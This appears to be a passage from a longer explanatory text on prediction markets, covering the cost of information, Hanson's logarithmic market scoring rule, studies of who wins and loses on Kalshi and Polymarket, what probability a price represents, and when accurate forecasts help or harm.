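Grossman and Stiglitz (1976) described how uninformed traders could infer information from a price. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), they let traders choose whether to buy the information or rely on the price.

In their model, an asset pays *u* = θ + ε. Anyone can pay *c* to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. The two are independent and normally distributed, and the ratio *n* = var(θ)/var(ε) measures the quality of the information. All traders have the same constant absolute risk aversion *a*. A share λ of them pay to learn θ, while the others see only the price *P*. To keep the formulas short, suppose cash earns no interest.

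An informed trader buys (θ − *P*)/(*a* var(ε)) units. She buys more when the asset is cheap for what she knows, and less when she is cautious or much of the risk remains. An uninformed trader buys an amount *X*(*P*) that depends only on the price. The supply per trader, *x*, varies at random and nobody sees it. Demand equals supply when

λ(θ − *P*)/(*a* var(ε)) + (1 − λ)*X*(*P*) = *x*.

Someone who sees the price can calculate every term that depends only on *P*. By rearranging the equation, she can therefore work out

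*w* = θ − (*a* var(ε)/λ)*x*.

She can't separate the two parts of *w*, so she can't tell whether the price is high because the news is good or because supply is short. The noise matters less when more traders are informed, since λ is in the denominator.

Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ, which is 0 if the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 if it reveals everything. For an informed trader, the remaining variance of the payoff is var(ε). For an uninformed trader, it is var(ε) + (1 − ρ²)var(θ), which is 1 + *n*(1 − ρ²) times as large. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that the benefit of being informed exactly matches the cost when exp(*ac*) equals the square root of this ratio. If some traders pay and others don't, both groups must be equally well off, because otherwise people would switch. Squaring both sides gives

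exp(2*ac*) = 1 + *n*(1 − ρ²), and therefore ρ² = 1 − (exp(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*.

With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *n* = 1, exp(0.2) is about 1.22 and ρ² is about 0.78. The price then accounts for 78% of the variation in what informed traders know. Anyone can see the price for free, so the research is worth buying only for the other 22%.

The next table keeps *a* and *n* at 1 and varies the cost. To calculate how many traders pay, it also assumes that ε has a variance of 1 and that supply has a standard deviation of 0.1.

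| Cost of information | ρ² | Share of traders who pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 70% |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19% |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 5% |

Above a cost of about 0.35 nobody pays, and the price reveals nothing.

The formula for ρ² does not include the amount of noise. If research costs 0.1 and the standard deviation of supply doubles to 0.2, traders find it harder to infer information from the price, so research becomes more profitable and more of them do it. The share of informed traders rises from 19% to 38%, which is exactly enough to bring ρ² back to 0.78. In this model, more noise therefore doesn't make the price less informative, as long as some traders still choose to stay uninformed.

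### Why a perfect price cannot last

Suppose that supply is constant and everyone knows it. If even a few traders learn θ, the others can work it out exactly from the price. Each informed trader could then stop paying and learn just as much, so all of them stop. But once nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and anyone who pays 0.1 for the information does better than the rest. So there is no equilibrium, whether or not anyone pays.

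Supporters of the efficient markets hypothesis knew that free information was sufficient for it to hold. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that free information was also necessary. Citing Hayek, they added that price systems matter only when information is costly.

They also showed that trade dwindles before the equilibrium disappears. As the noise shrinks towards zero, or as the information becomes perfect, the share of informed traders and the volume of trade both fall towards zero. A market with a highly informative price is therefore likely to have little trade, because its traders nearly agree.

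This result suggests that listing more contracts may not fix uninformative prices. Grossman and Stiglitz considered adding an event contract on whether the asset's payoff would be above average. Under weak assumptions, the prices of the asset and the contract together would reveal θ. Nobody would then pay to learn it, and the equilibrium would collapse.

### Fans, farmers and sponsors

Event contracts have no random supply, because every Yes contract has a matching No and the net supply is always zero. Any noise that hides what informed traders know, and so lets them recoup the cost of learning it, has to come from other traders.

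Noise traders are one source of the money that pays for research. Suppose a candidate's fans will buy 20,000 contracts at any price up to 0.65, and the contract is worth 0.60. Whoever sells to them at 0.65 can expect to make $1,000 in total. If it costs $400 to find out what the contract is worth, one or two people can afford to do it. But as they compete to sell to the fans, the price falls and so does their profit. At 0.61 the fans lose only $200 on average, which is less than one researcher's costs, so the average price has to stay at 0.62 or higher for anyone to break even.

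Hedgers also pay for the information in the price. A farmer who wants insurance against a dry June may knowingly overpay for a contract that pays out if June is dry. Because she is buying insurance, a speculator who sells to her has no reason to suspect that she knows something he doesn't. The no-trade theorem leaves out traders like her because it assumes that nobody has any insurance left to buy.

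A third source is an operator who wants the forecast and pays for it. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) proposed market scoring rules to solve two problems with ordinary information markets: trade is often thin, and it depends on irrational participation. Chen and Pennock explain that traders gain what the operator loses, so even people who know the no-trade theorem have a reason to take part.

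### A market maker that pays for improvements

The most widely used version is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The operator sells contracts on each of *N* possible outcomes and keeps count of how many it has sold. If *q*ᵢ is the number sold on outcome *i*, the traders have paid in total the change since the start in

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + … + exp(*q*_N/*b*)),

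where *b* is a number that the operator chooses. A trader who changes the quantities from *q* to *q*′ pays *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The price of a small additional amount of outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose *b* is 100, amounts are in dollars and there are two outcomes, a dry June and a wet one. Both prices start at 0.50. A trader who thinks the chance of a dry June is 80% buys dry-June contracts until their price reaches 0.80. She buys about 139 contracts for $91.63, an average of 66 cents each. A second trader with better information then moves the price to 0.90.

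| | June is dry | June is wet |
|---|---|---|
| First trader, from 0.50 to 0.80 | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Second trader, from 0.80 to 0.90 | +$11.78 | −$69.31 |
| Operator | −$58.78 | +$160.94 |

If 90% is the right probability, the operator pays an average of $36.81 to improve the forecast from 50% to 90%. The loss would have been the same if one trader had moved the price the whole way. Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a market scoring rule costs no more with a group than with an individual.

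The operator loses most when traders push the price of the correct outcome to 1. If all the prices start equal, this maximum loss is *b* ln *N* for *N* outcomes, or $69.31 with *b* = 100 and two outcomes. It grows slowly with the number of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and the operator of a single market on all of them could lose at most $693, the same as with ten separate markets. A market on a million combinations would therefore be affordable, although calculating the prices can be difficult.

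Choosing *b* is harder than using the formula, and Chen and Pennock call the choice more art than science. If a trader buys ten contracts when the price is 0.50, the price rises to 0.73 with *b* = 10, to 0.525 with *b* = 100 and to 0.5025 with *b* = 1,000. A small *b* lets a careless purchase distort the forecast, while a large one means traders need a lot of money to correct a wrong forecast.

The choice of *b* also limits how much research the market can finance. Someone who discovers the answer when the price is 0.50 earns *b* ln 2, so with *b* = 100 nobody should spend more than $69.31 to find out. An operator who wants a trader to commission a decisive $5,000 poll needs a *b* of at least 7,214. Even that may not be enough if two traders might commission the same poll, because the one who trades second earns nothing.

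### When further information is cheap

Galanis and Mikhalishchev studied a market with this kind of operator in which traders can buy a further signal before each trade. Without such signals, a contract's price can fail to pool what traders know unless the contract is separable. Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved that if a contract pays a different amount in every possible state of the world, its price will eventually reveal its true value once signals are cheap enough, whoever trades and whatever they know at first. As signals become cheaper, the average opinion in a poll gets steadily more accurate, but a market can go from failing to pool information to succeeding after a small fall in the cost.

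An event contract pays only 1 or 0, so it cannot pay a different amount in every state. One that pays 1 in at least two states and 0 in at least two others belongs to a class of contracts that can fail however little the signals cost, unless they are free. An example is a contract on whether two coins differ. Suppose they differ 99% of the time, although each coin is equally likely to land either way. Ann and Ben both value the contract at 0.99, whatever they see. If the operator pays $100 for each point of quadratic score, learning the answer is worth only about $1 on average. If finding out costs $2, nobody does, and the price stays at 0.99 even when the coins match. If the cost fell to 20 cents, the same would happen with coins that differed 99.9% of the time. This failure does little harm to forecasts, because a price of 0.99 would be close to the truth 99 times in 100.

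Real traders may buy more information than these models predict. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite several experiments in which traders tended to buy too much information and prices were more accurate when they bought more. Traders who overestimate what their research will earn them may therefore pay part of the cost of an informative price.

### Who loses on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's records identify who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used these records in *Makers and Takers* to calculate returns on 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. In that period, takers paid a fee of up to 1.75 cents per contract and makers paid none.

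| Buyer | Average return after fees |
|---|---|
| Takers, all prices | −31.46% |
| Makers, all prices | −9.64% |
| All buyers paying 10 cents or less | Worse than −60% |
| Makers paying 50 cents or more | +2.6% |

These averages count every contract equally, however much money people staked on it, so they don't mean that traders as a group lost a fifth or a third of their money. If a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, the buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of her stake. The person on the other side pays 95 cents and gains the same 2 cents, a return of 2.1%. The average of the two returns is about −19%, even though the two traders together lose no money.

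The people who pay, then, are mostly those who buy contracts on unlikely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small chances. In their preferred version, the average trader takes a 10% chance to be 13.6%. Without the overestimation, the model predicted that makers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, the opposite of what happened.

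Bürgi and colleagues also asked why better-informed traders had not competed these profits away. Half of the contracts attracted less than $9,000 in total stakes, too little to interest a professional investor. The 2.6% return also has a standard deviation of 33%, and traders may not have known about the pattern before anyone documented it.

Money lost on cheap contracts does not necessarily pay for research, because someone can profit by selling every longshot without knowing anything about the events. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades to find out whether informed traders get a share of this money. They compared contracts about a single person or company, on which somebody may have inside knowledge, with contracts on broad matters such as inflation or stock indices.

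One of the single-name contracts was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. In the week before it settled, traders exchanged 888,006 contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a relative of Bezos had mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and that fraternity members had traded on them. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. People kept trading with strangers who knew more than they did. Under Galanis's theorem, they would not have done so if everyone had known about the fraternity. The members got the information for free, and the money they made on it came from the people who bought Yes from them.

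Bartlett and O'Hara found that trades moved prices more on single-name contracts than on broad ones, and that nearly all of the movement was permanent, which suggests that informed people were trading. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on single-name contracts, compared with 0.82 cents on broad ones, even though they can't tell who is informed and so should do worse in such markets. On single-name contracts they lost more when they were wrong (23.13 cents) than they gained when they were right (16.34 cents), but they were right 63.4% of the time.

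Makers still profited because takers bought too many Yes contracts, at prices above the rate at which these events happened. The takers' losses more than covered what makers lost to informed traders. Money therefore flows from optimists to makers, and from makers to people with information. This flow was strongest where inside information was most common, so makers had no need to leave those markets. Kalshi also pays some traders for posting offers, but Bartlett and O'Hara judged the sums negligible compared with the optimists' losses.

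On Polymarket, too, a small group takes most of the winnings. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. The same research found that 69% of accounts lost money, according to Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*. Most of these losses were probably small. Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that the typical user spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2, while 7% made more than $1,000 and 9% lost a similar amount.

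It is less clear that the winners earn their money by knowing more about events. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly posted offers while unsuccessful ones accepted them, and that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' results. In research by Della Vedova, described in a Bloomberg analysis carried by The Edge Singapore, ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than automated ones but lost tens of millions of dollars because they bought late and at bad prices. The automated traders did better by trading early. That speed sometimes brings news into the price sooner, but some of the profit is a reward for being quick or for keeping offers available.

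In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) sorted Kalshi's traders in the 2024 US elections by how active they were. People who made a single trade put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of all volume, put 64% of their volume in the main contract on Donald Trump and had the highest returns. This fits a market in which casual supporters lose money to professionals. But most of the money depended on one election, and if Harris had won, the ranking might have been reversed. Among people with more than 100 trades, the politics of their home area had no connection with which side they took, which is better evidence that active traders weren't simply backing the candidate they preferred.

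### Money tied up for years

Even a trader who is sure a price is wrong may leave it alone if the contract settles far in the future. Suppose an event two years away has a 5% chance, and safe government bonds will return 8% over that time. A No contract pays 0.95 on average, so it beats the bonds only if it costs less than about 0.88, which means Yes must trade above 0.12. A Yes contract beats the bonds only if it costs less than about 0.046. At any price between 0.046 and 0.12, a trader who knows the true chance and cares only about average returns would rather buy bonds. Most of this range lies above 5% because betting against an unlikely event ties up much more money than betting on it.

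In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) calls this the long-horizon problem. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, but few long-dated contracts had settled since then. Maresca therefore simulated markets with ten traders, each run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each trader received $10,000 and the results of 200 random draws that hinted at the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. The traders could buy contracts or keep their cash for bonds and shares. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination of conditions.

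| Contract settles in | Interest on positions | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of this increase. The effect on participation was much larger. Interest had less effect on the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, which was 2.7 cents at the end of the two-year markets without interest and 2.3 cents with it.

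Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. A theoretical model by Werner Antweiler, extended to fit the experiment, predicted an error of about 6 points. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen had found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points on the exchange Intrade for contracts with more than 100 days to run. The experiment's design may explain part of the difference. Maresca left out cautious traders because they rarely bought contracts in trial runs. The traders also received their hints for free and could use them at once, so they never had to decide whether to pay for research. A person who spends $5,000 on research into an event two years away has to recover that money as well as the interest on her stake.

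## What probability the price stands for

In Grossman's model, traders learn from the price until they all hold the same estimate, and the price reflects that shared estimate. Real traders often still disagree. If some think a candidate has a 40% chance and others think she has an 80% chance, a price of 0.60 might be the average of their beliefs, but nothing so far guarantees that it is.

The economists who introduced the Iowa markets cited Hayek for the idea that prices combine what traders know. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that Hayek argued this "broadly but vaguely". He worked out what the price would be in a market whose traders disagree, take the price as given and don't treat it as evidence.

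### Sixty percent of the traders

Suppose ten traders each have $100 and care only about their average gain. Those who think the chance of a dry June is above the price spend all $100 on Yes, and those who think it is below the price spend all $100 on No.

At a price of *p*, $100 buys 100/*p* Yes contracts or 100/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No. If a share *s* of the traders buy Yes, then

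*s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), and therefore *s* = *p*.

At a price of 0.60, for example, six traders spend $600 on 1,000 Yes contracts, and four spend $400 on 1,000 No contracts. The price means only that 60% of the traders put the chance above 60%. If some traders have more to spend than others, it means that traders who put the chance above 60% have 60% of the money.

The mean belief could be very different from the price. If the six buyers of Yes think the chance is barely above 60% and the other four are certain of a wet June, the mean is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the six are certain of a dry June and the other four think the chance is barely below 60%, the mean is about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In general, at a price of *p*, the mean belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and narrows as the price approaches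 0 or 1. At a price of 0.05, for example, the mean must be below 0.10.

The price can differ from the mean belief even when beliefs are less extreme than this. If they are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, the mean is 80% but the price is 0.71.

Manski showed that the price stays the same when traders revise their estimates after seeing it, as long as nobody's estimate crosses the price. A trader who starts at 80%, sees a price of 0.60 and lowers her estimate to 65% still spends her $100 on Yes.

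### Traders who hold something back

In Manski's model, traders stake everything on the smallest advantage. He had circulated a draft in 2004, and replies soon followed. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) both replaced these traders with risk-averse ones.

Both replies give special attention to logarithmic utility. A trader with logarithmic utility values every doubling of her wealth equally and never risks losing all of it. If she has wealth *w* and belief *q*, she chooses the number of contracts *x* that maximises

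*q* ln(*w* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*w* − *xp*).

She buys *x* = *w*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts, where a negative number means that she buys No. Her purchase is proportional to her wealth *w* and to the gap between her belief *q* and the price *p*. Purchases of Yes and No match when the price equals the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs.

Suppose three traders have $100, $100 and $800, and put the chance of an event at 30%, 50% and 70%. The price is

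(100 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.7)/1,000 = 0.64,

although the simple mean of their beliefs is 0.50. At this price the rich trader stakes $133 on Yes, the other two stake $53 and $22 on No, and the winning side collects the $208. If all three were equally rich, the price would be 0.50.

Gamblers call this way of choosing stakes Kelly betting, and many stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed that such a gambler bets exactly as if she had moved her belief part of the way towards the price. Her weight in the price shrinks in the same proportion as her stake. If the rich trader staked a quarter of the recommended amount, she would count as if she had $200, and the price would be 0.55.

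Exponential utility, the constant absolute risk aversion that Grossman assumed, gives another kind of average. In *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) proved that when traders with this utility trade repeatedly with an automated market maker, the price converges to the geometric mean of their beliefs, whatever order they trade in. With two outcomes, this is easiest to calculate from odds. Beliefs of 50% and 90% correspond to odds of 1 and 9. Their geometric mean is 3, since 3 × 3 = 1 × 9, and odds of 3 give a price of 0.75. The ordinary mean of the two beliefs would be 0.70.

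The same three traders, with the same beliefs and the same money, can therefore produce very different prices.

| How the three traders bet | Price |
|---|---|
| They stake everything on any advantage, as Manski assumed | 0.70 |
| They have logarithmic utility | 0.64 |
| The same, but the rich trader stakes a quarter as much | 0.55 |
| They have exponential utility and equal tolerance for risk | 0.50 |

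Someone who sees only the price can't tell which row applies, and more data may not settle the matter. Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey (2026) show in *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* that a full history of prices and trading volume can be consistent with either outcome if the observer doesn't know the mix of informed traders, noise traders and manipulators.

### How far the price is from the mean belief

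The three traders disagree a great deal, and one of them holds most of the money. Gjerstad argued, as did Wolfers and Zitzewitz, that under more ordinary conditions the price stays close to the traders' mean belief.

Gjerstad measured traders' caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for logarithmic utility. He assumed that wealth is unrelated to belief and that beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean. If the coefficient is below 1, the price tends to lie between the mean and 0.50, and if it is above 1, the price is farther from 0.50 than the mean is. Other researchers typically estimate the coefficient at between 0.5 and 1.5. In one set of examples, with most beliefs near the middle of the range, the price is within 0.8 cents of the mean for estimates between 0.68 and 0.97.

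Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap between the price and the mean belief was typically within one percentage point when beliefs were spread over ten points, and they called Manski's model a worst case. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Assuming that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which distributions of belief could produce both numbers. The mean belief was between 54% and 59% under every assumption they tried, including Manski's.

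Their largest dataset came from a contest in which about 1,300 people per game stated the probability that each American football team would win. The average answer was close to the price on a betting exchange. Where the two differed, the price was further from 0.50, which fit a coefficient of about 5. Comparing stock option prices with a survey of consumers suggested a coefficient of 1 or 2. These comparisons suggest that large gaps between prices and average beliefs are unlikely, but the people who stated their beliefs weren't the people who set the prices. Because the coefficients differ, they also give little support to any single formula.

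*Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that, among risk-averse traders who share a utility function, only logarithmic utility guarantees that the price exactly matches their mean belief. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, point out that this match also requires traders to rely on their own prior information, and that whether they do depends on the market's rules and on who is trading.

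Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) dismissed the dispute as a distraction. It argued that supporters had claimed that the price predicts events well, not that it equals the mean belief, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine beliefs. This is a fair defence of using the prices, but it rests on their record of accuracy rather than on an argument about what they must contain.

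The mean belief may not be the right target for a price. In the earlier drug example, each of the two laboratories put the chance that the drug worked at 50%, although their combined results proved that it did. Any weighted average of their beliefs is still 50%. The replies to Manski explain how a market can average opinions, but averaging opinions does not pool the evidence behind them.

### Whether money goes to those who know more

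A wealth-weighted mean is a better forecast than a simple one if people are rich because they forecast well, but it may be worse if their wealth came from something unrelated, such as an inheritance.

Betting itself moves money towards better forecasters. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that after each event, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happened and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it didn't. For the three traders, starting from a price of 0.64, this gives:

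| Belief | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100 | $47 | $194 |
| 50% | $100 | $78 | $139 |
| 70% | $800 | $875 | $667 |

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if we treat each trader's share of the wealth as the probability that she is right. If the three then bet on a similar event without changing their minds, the new price will be 0.67 or 0.59.

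Suppose the traders bet on a long series of such events, half of which happen. After 20 events the price is 0.60. After 40 it is 0.53, because the trader who believed 50% now has 78% of the money. The price approaches the right frequency even though none of the traders has changed their beliefs.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also limit how much worse the market's forecasts can be than those of its best trader. They scored forecasts by log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Over any series of events, the market's total loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with a tenth of the money, the limit is 2.3 in total, however many events there are. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

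The guarantee is only useful if the same people bet against one another many times and little new money arrives. That could be true of a sports market, but US presidential elections take place every four years, and people join the market each time with money they made elsewhere.

Crane and Strumpf provide some evidence on this from Kalshi's 2024 presidential contracts. The few traders with more than 5,000 trades, who did most of the trading, paid prices implying they would win 51.8% of the time, and they won 50.8% of the time. People who traded only once paid prices implying 43.8% and won 27.5% of the time. Most of the money therefore came from people who paid close to fair prices. But someone who buys equal amounts of Yes and No at market prices will also pay close to fair prices, whatever she knows. All of these bets also depended on one election, and people who lost their first bet may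 have stopped trading while the winners had more to bet with.

Limits on stakes also change the weights. PredictIt, a smaller exchange, allowed each trader at most $850 per contract, so a rich or confident trader couldn't have much more weight in the price than anyone else. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, its prices implied an average 53% chance that Donald Trump would win. Prices on exchanges without such a cap implied 57% to 60%. The exchanges also had different traders, which may explain some of the gap.

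### How far the price moves on news

Even if the price equals the mean belief, it may not respond to news the way a single rational person's belief would. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2015) explains why, using the example of a football match between Italy and Denmark.

Suppose traders' initial beliefs about an Italian win are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each trader has $100 and stakes all of it, as in Manski's model. The price starts at 0.50, with half of the traders backing Italy. Traders then learn that a Danish player is injured, and all agree that such news is four times as likely if Italy is going to win as if it is not. A trader who started at 50% should now put the probability of an Italian win at 80%.

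If the price rose to 0.80, the same half of the traders would still back Italy, but their $100 would buy only 125 contracts each, while Denmark's supporters could buy 500 each at 0.20. The number of contracts bought on each side would no longer match, so the price can't rise that far. It stops at 0.67, where two thirds of the traders back Italy. The marginal trader, who is indifferent between the two sides, started out believing that Italy had only a one in three chance, and so is more sceptical about Italy than the marginal trader before the good news.

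Risk aversion reduces this effect but doesn't usually remove it. With logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the price would rise to 0.72, the mean of the traders' updated beliefs. That is lower than the 0.80 someone would get by updating the old mean. The price would rise all the way to 0.80 only with exponential utility, because gains and losses from the price change then don't affect the traders' willingness to take risks.

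Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that the price underreacts more to news when initial beliefs are more widely spread, and doesn't underreact if everyone starts from the same belief. In a market that is evenly balanced at first, later news tends to push the price further in the direction of its first move before it partly reverses. Underreaction also leaves favourites too cheap and long shots too expensive, which is one possible explanation for the losses on cheap Kalshi contracts.

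Learning from the price doesn't stop the price from underreacting to information if traders start with different priors. The same two economists found underreaction in a rational expectations equilibrium too, in an earlier paper, *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (2009).

### Why wheat raises no such question

In the small wheat market, the price of 6.50 happened to equal the average of the eight traders' values and costs. If the keenest buyer had valued a tonne at 30 instead of 10, the average would have been 9, but the equilibrium price would still have been between 6 and 7, and the same four people would have traded. The difference between the price and the average would not have been a flaw, because the price only had to separate those who would end up with wheat from those who wouldn't.

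Manski's price of 0.60 can separate buyers of Yes from buyers of No, and balance purchases and sales, without matching the evidence about the weather. This is a problem only when a reservoir manager who hasn't traded takes 0.60 as the chance of a dry June.

Wealth affects both wheat markets and prediction markets. A rich baker can outbid a poor one for flour, which affects who gets the bread. That may be unfair, but it doesn't make the price wrong. In a prediction market, a rich trader's mistake can mislead, through the price, people who never traded with her.

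### What counts as a dry June

Whatever average the price represents, it concerns whether the contract will pay, which can differ from whether the event people have in mind will happen. The dry-June contract pays according to the rain gauge at one station, and that gauge may miss a storm ten kilometres away.

Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, studied Polymarket by observing the platform and its online communities, then interviewing 27 people as they looked at real markets. Users can suggest questions, but a team at the company decides which to list. One participant explained that moderators would reject a question as vague as whether a new iPhone will be a success. A question about whether sales will exceed a certain number would be easier to settle, but narrower.

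Some outcomes are disputed even when the wording looks clear. According to another participant, anyone who proposes an outcome on Polymarket or challenges one must put up a $750 bond. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA then vote on the disputed outcome. The participant worried that a rich trader could buy enough tokens to win the vote.

Traders have to allow for such risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a contract will settle the wrong way, whatever happens. If the event has a 60% chance, the contract pays with probability

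0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59,

which hardly matters. If the event has a 2% chance, the same calculation gives 6.8%, so a trader who cares only about average gains would pay more than three times what the event alone would justify.

Rohanifar and colleagues also found that people who see a percentage can forget all this and read more certainty into the price than the traders behind it had. One participant said that a number on an outcome "stops feeling like an opinion", even though she knew it came from guesses and incentives. Another said that he would bet against his own candidate to make a defeat easier to bear, and complained that other users would take the bet for a prediction. With 27 participants, many of them new to cryptocurrency, the study can't establish how often hedging distorts a price or how often a contract settles wrongly.

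## What an accurate price is worth, and what happens when people act on it

A contract on a dry June may trade at exactly the right probability and still do nobody any good. Unlike a change in the price of tin, a rise in the contract's price from 0.60 to 0.90 does not redirect resources by itself. It affects the use of water, seed and labour only when somebody reads it and changes a decision.

### Knowing first

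In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) asked what it is worth to know early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather. He called this foreknowledge and distinguished it from discovery, which means finding facts that would otherwise stay hidden. Event contracts mostly reward foreknowledge, since they pay only when the outcome is known.

In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have either 200 units (state *a*, with 60% probability) or 80 units (state *b*, with 40% probability). People can trade claims to corn in either state. A claim to one unit in state *a* costs 0.30 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in state *b* costs 0.50, because corn will be scarcer in that state.

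Someone who secretly learns that state *a* is coming can sell her claims on state *b*, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units. That buys her another 133 units in state *a*. But if everyone learns the same thing at once, nobody will buy claims on state *b*. Their price falls to zero, the price of claims on state *a* rises to 0.50, and everyone ends up with the corn they started with, so the news is worth nothing to the community as a whole.

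She can do better still by speculating. At the old prices, all her corn and claims are worth 200 units, enough to buy 667 claims on state *a*. After buying them, she wants everyone to hear the news, because her claims will then be worth 333 units. This supports the view of prediction market advocates that informed traders have a reason to spread what they know, but it doesn't show that the others are better off for hearing it.

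Hirshleifer also explained how betting can pay for too much research. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society because it helps breeders. An owner who is sure of his horse might expect to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough for him to stage the race alone. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will gladly share the cost, although at most one of them can be right.

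### A forecast that ruins insurance

An accurate forecast can make everyone worse off. Suppose Ann's field is on a hill and yields 100 tonnes of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Ben's field floods in wet years, so it yields nothing then and 100 tonnes in a dry year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the tonnes of grain they end up with.

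Ann and Ben can insure each other with event contracts priced in grain. Ann buys 100 contracts that pay out in a dry year, at a price of 0.50, and Ben sells them to her. Each then has 50 tonnes whatever the weather, with a utility of √50, or 7.07.

Now suppose a perfect public forecast arrives before they trade. In a year that everyone knows will be dry, the contract costs 1 and gives Ann no insurance. Each farmer has an even chance of 100 tonnes or none, so expected utility is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. That is the utility of a certain 25 tonnes, so each would give up as much as half of an insured harvest to stop the forecast.

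In this example, the less accurate the forecast is, the less it harms the farmers. If it puts the chance of a dry year at either 80% or 20%, they can still insure at the new price, but one of them gets 80 tonnes and the other 20. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer's expected utility is 6.71, equivalent to a certain 45 tonnes.

A forecast harms Ann and Ben only if it is published before they sign their contracts, and Hirshleifer thought it more realistic that people have already adjusted their positions when news arrives. A market that reaches the right price early can therefore be a poor place to buy insurance, even though its price is useful to people who want a forecast.

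### A forecast that changes what people plant

The forecast has a very different value if the farmers can act on it. Suppose each can choose among three crops before the season. One yields 100 tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, another does the reverse, and a hardy crop yields 60 tonnes either way. Without a forecast, both farmers plant the hardy crop. With a perfect forecast, each plants the right crop for the year and harvests 100 tonnes, a gain of 40 tonnes per farm.

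If the farmers care only about the average harvest, they will abandon the hardy crop only when one kind of weather is more than 60% likely. A forecast of 80% is worth 20 tonnes to each of them, because the crop suited to the likelier weather then yields 80 tonnes on average, compared with 60 for the hardy crop. A forecast of 58% is worth nothing to them, even if it is perfectly calibrated and was expensive to produce, because they plant the hardy crop anyway.

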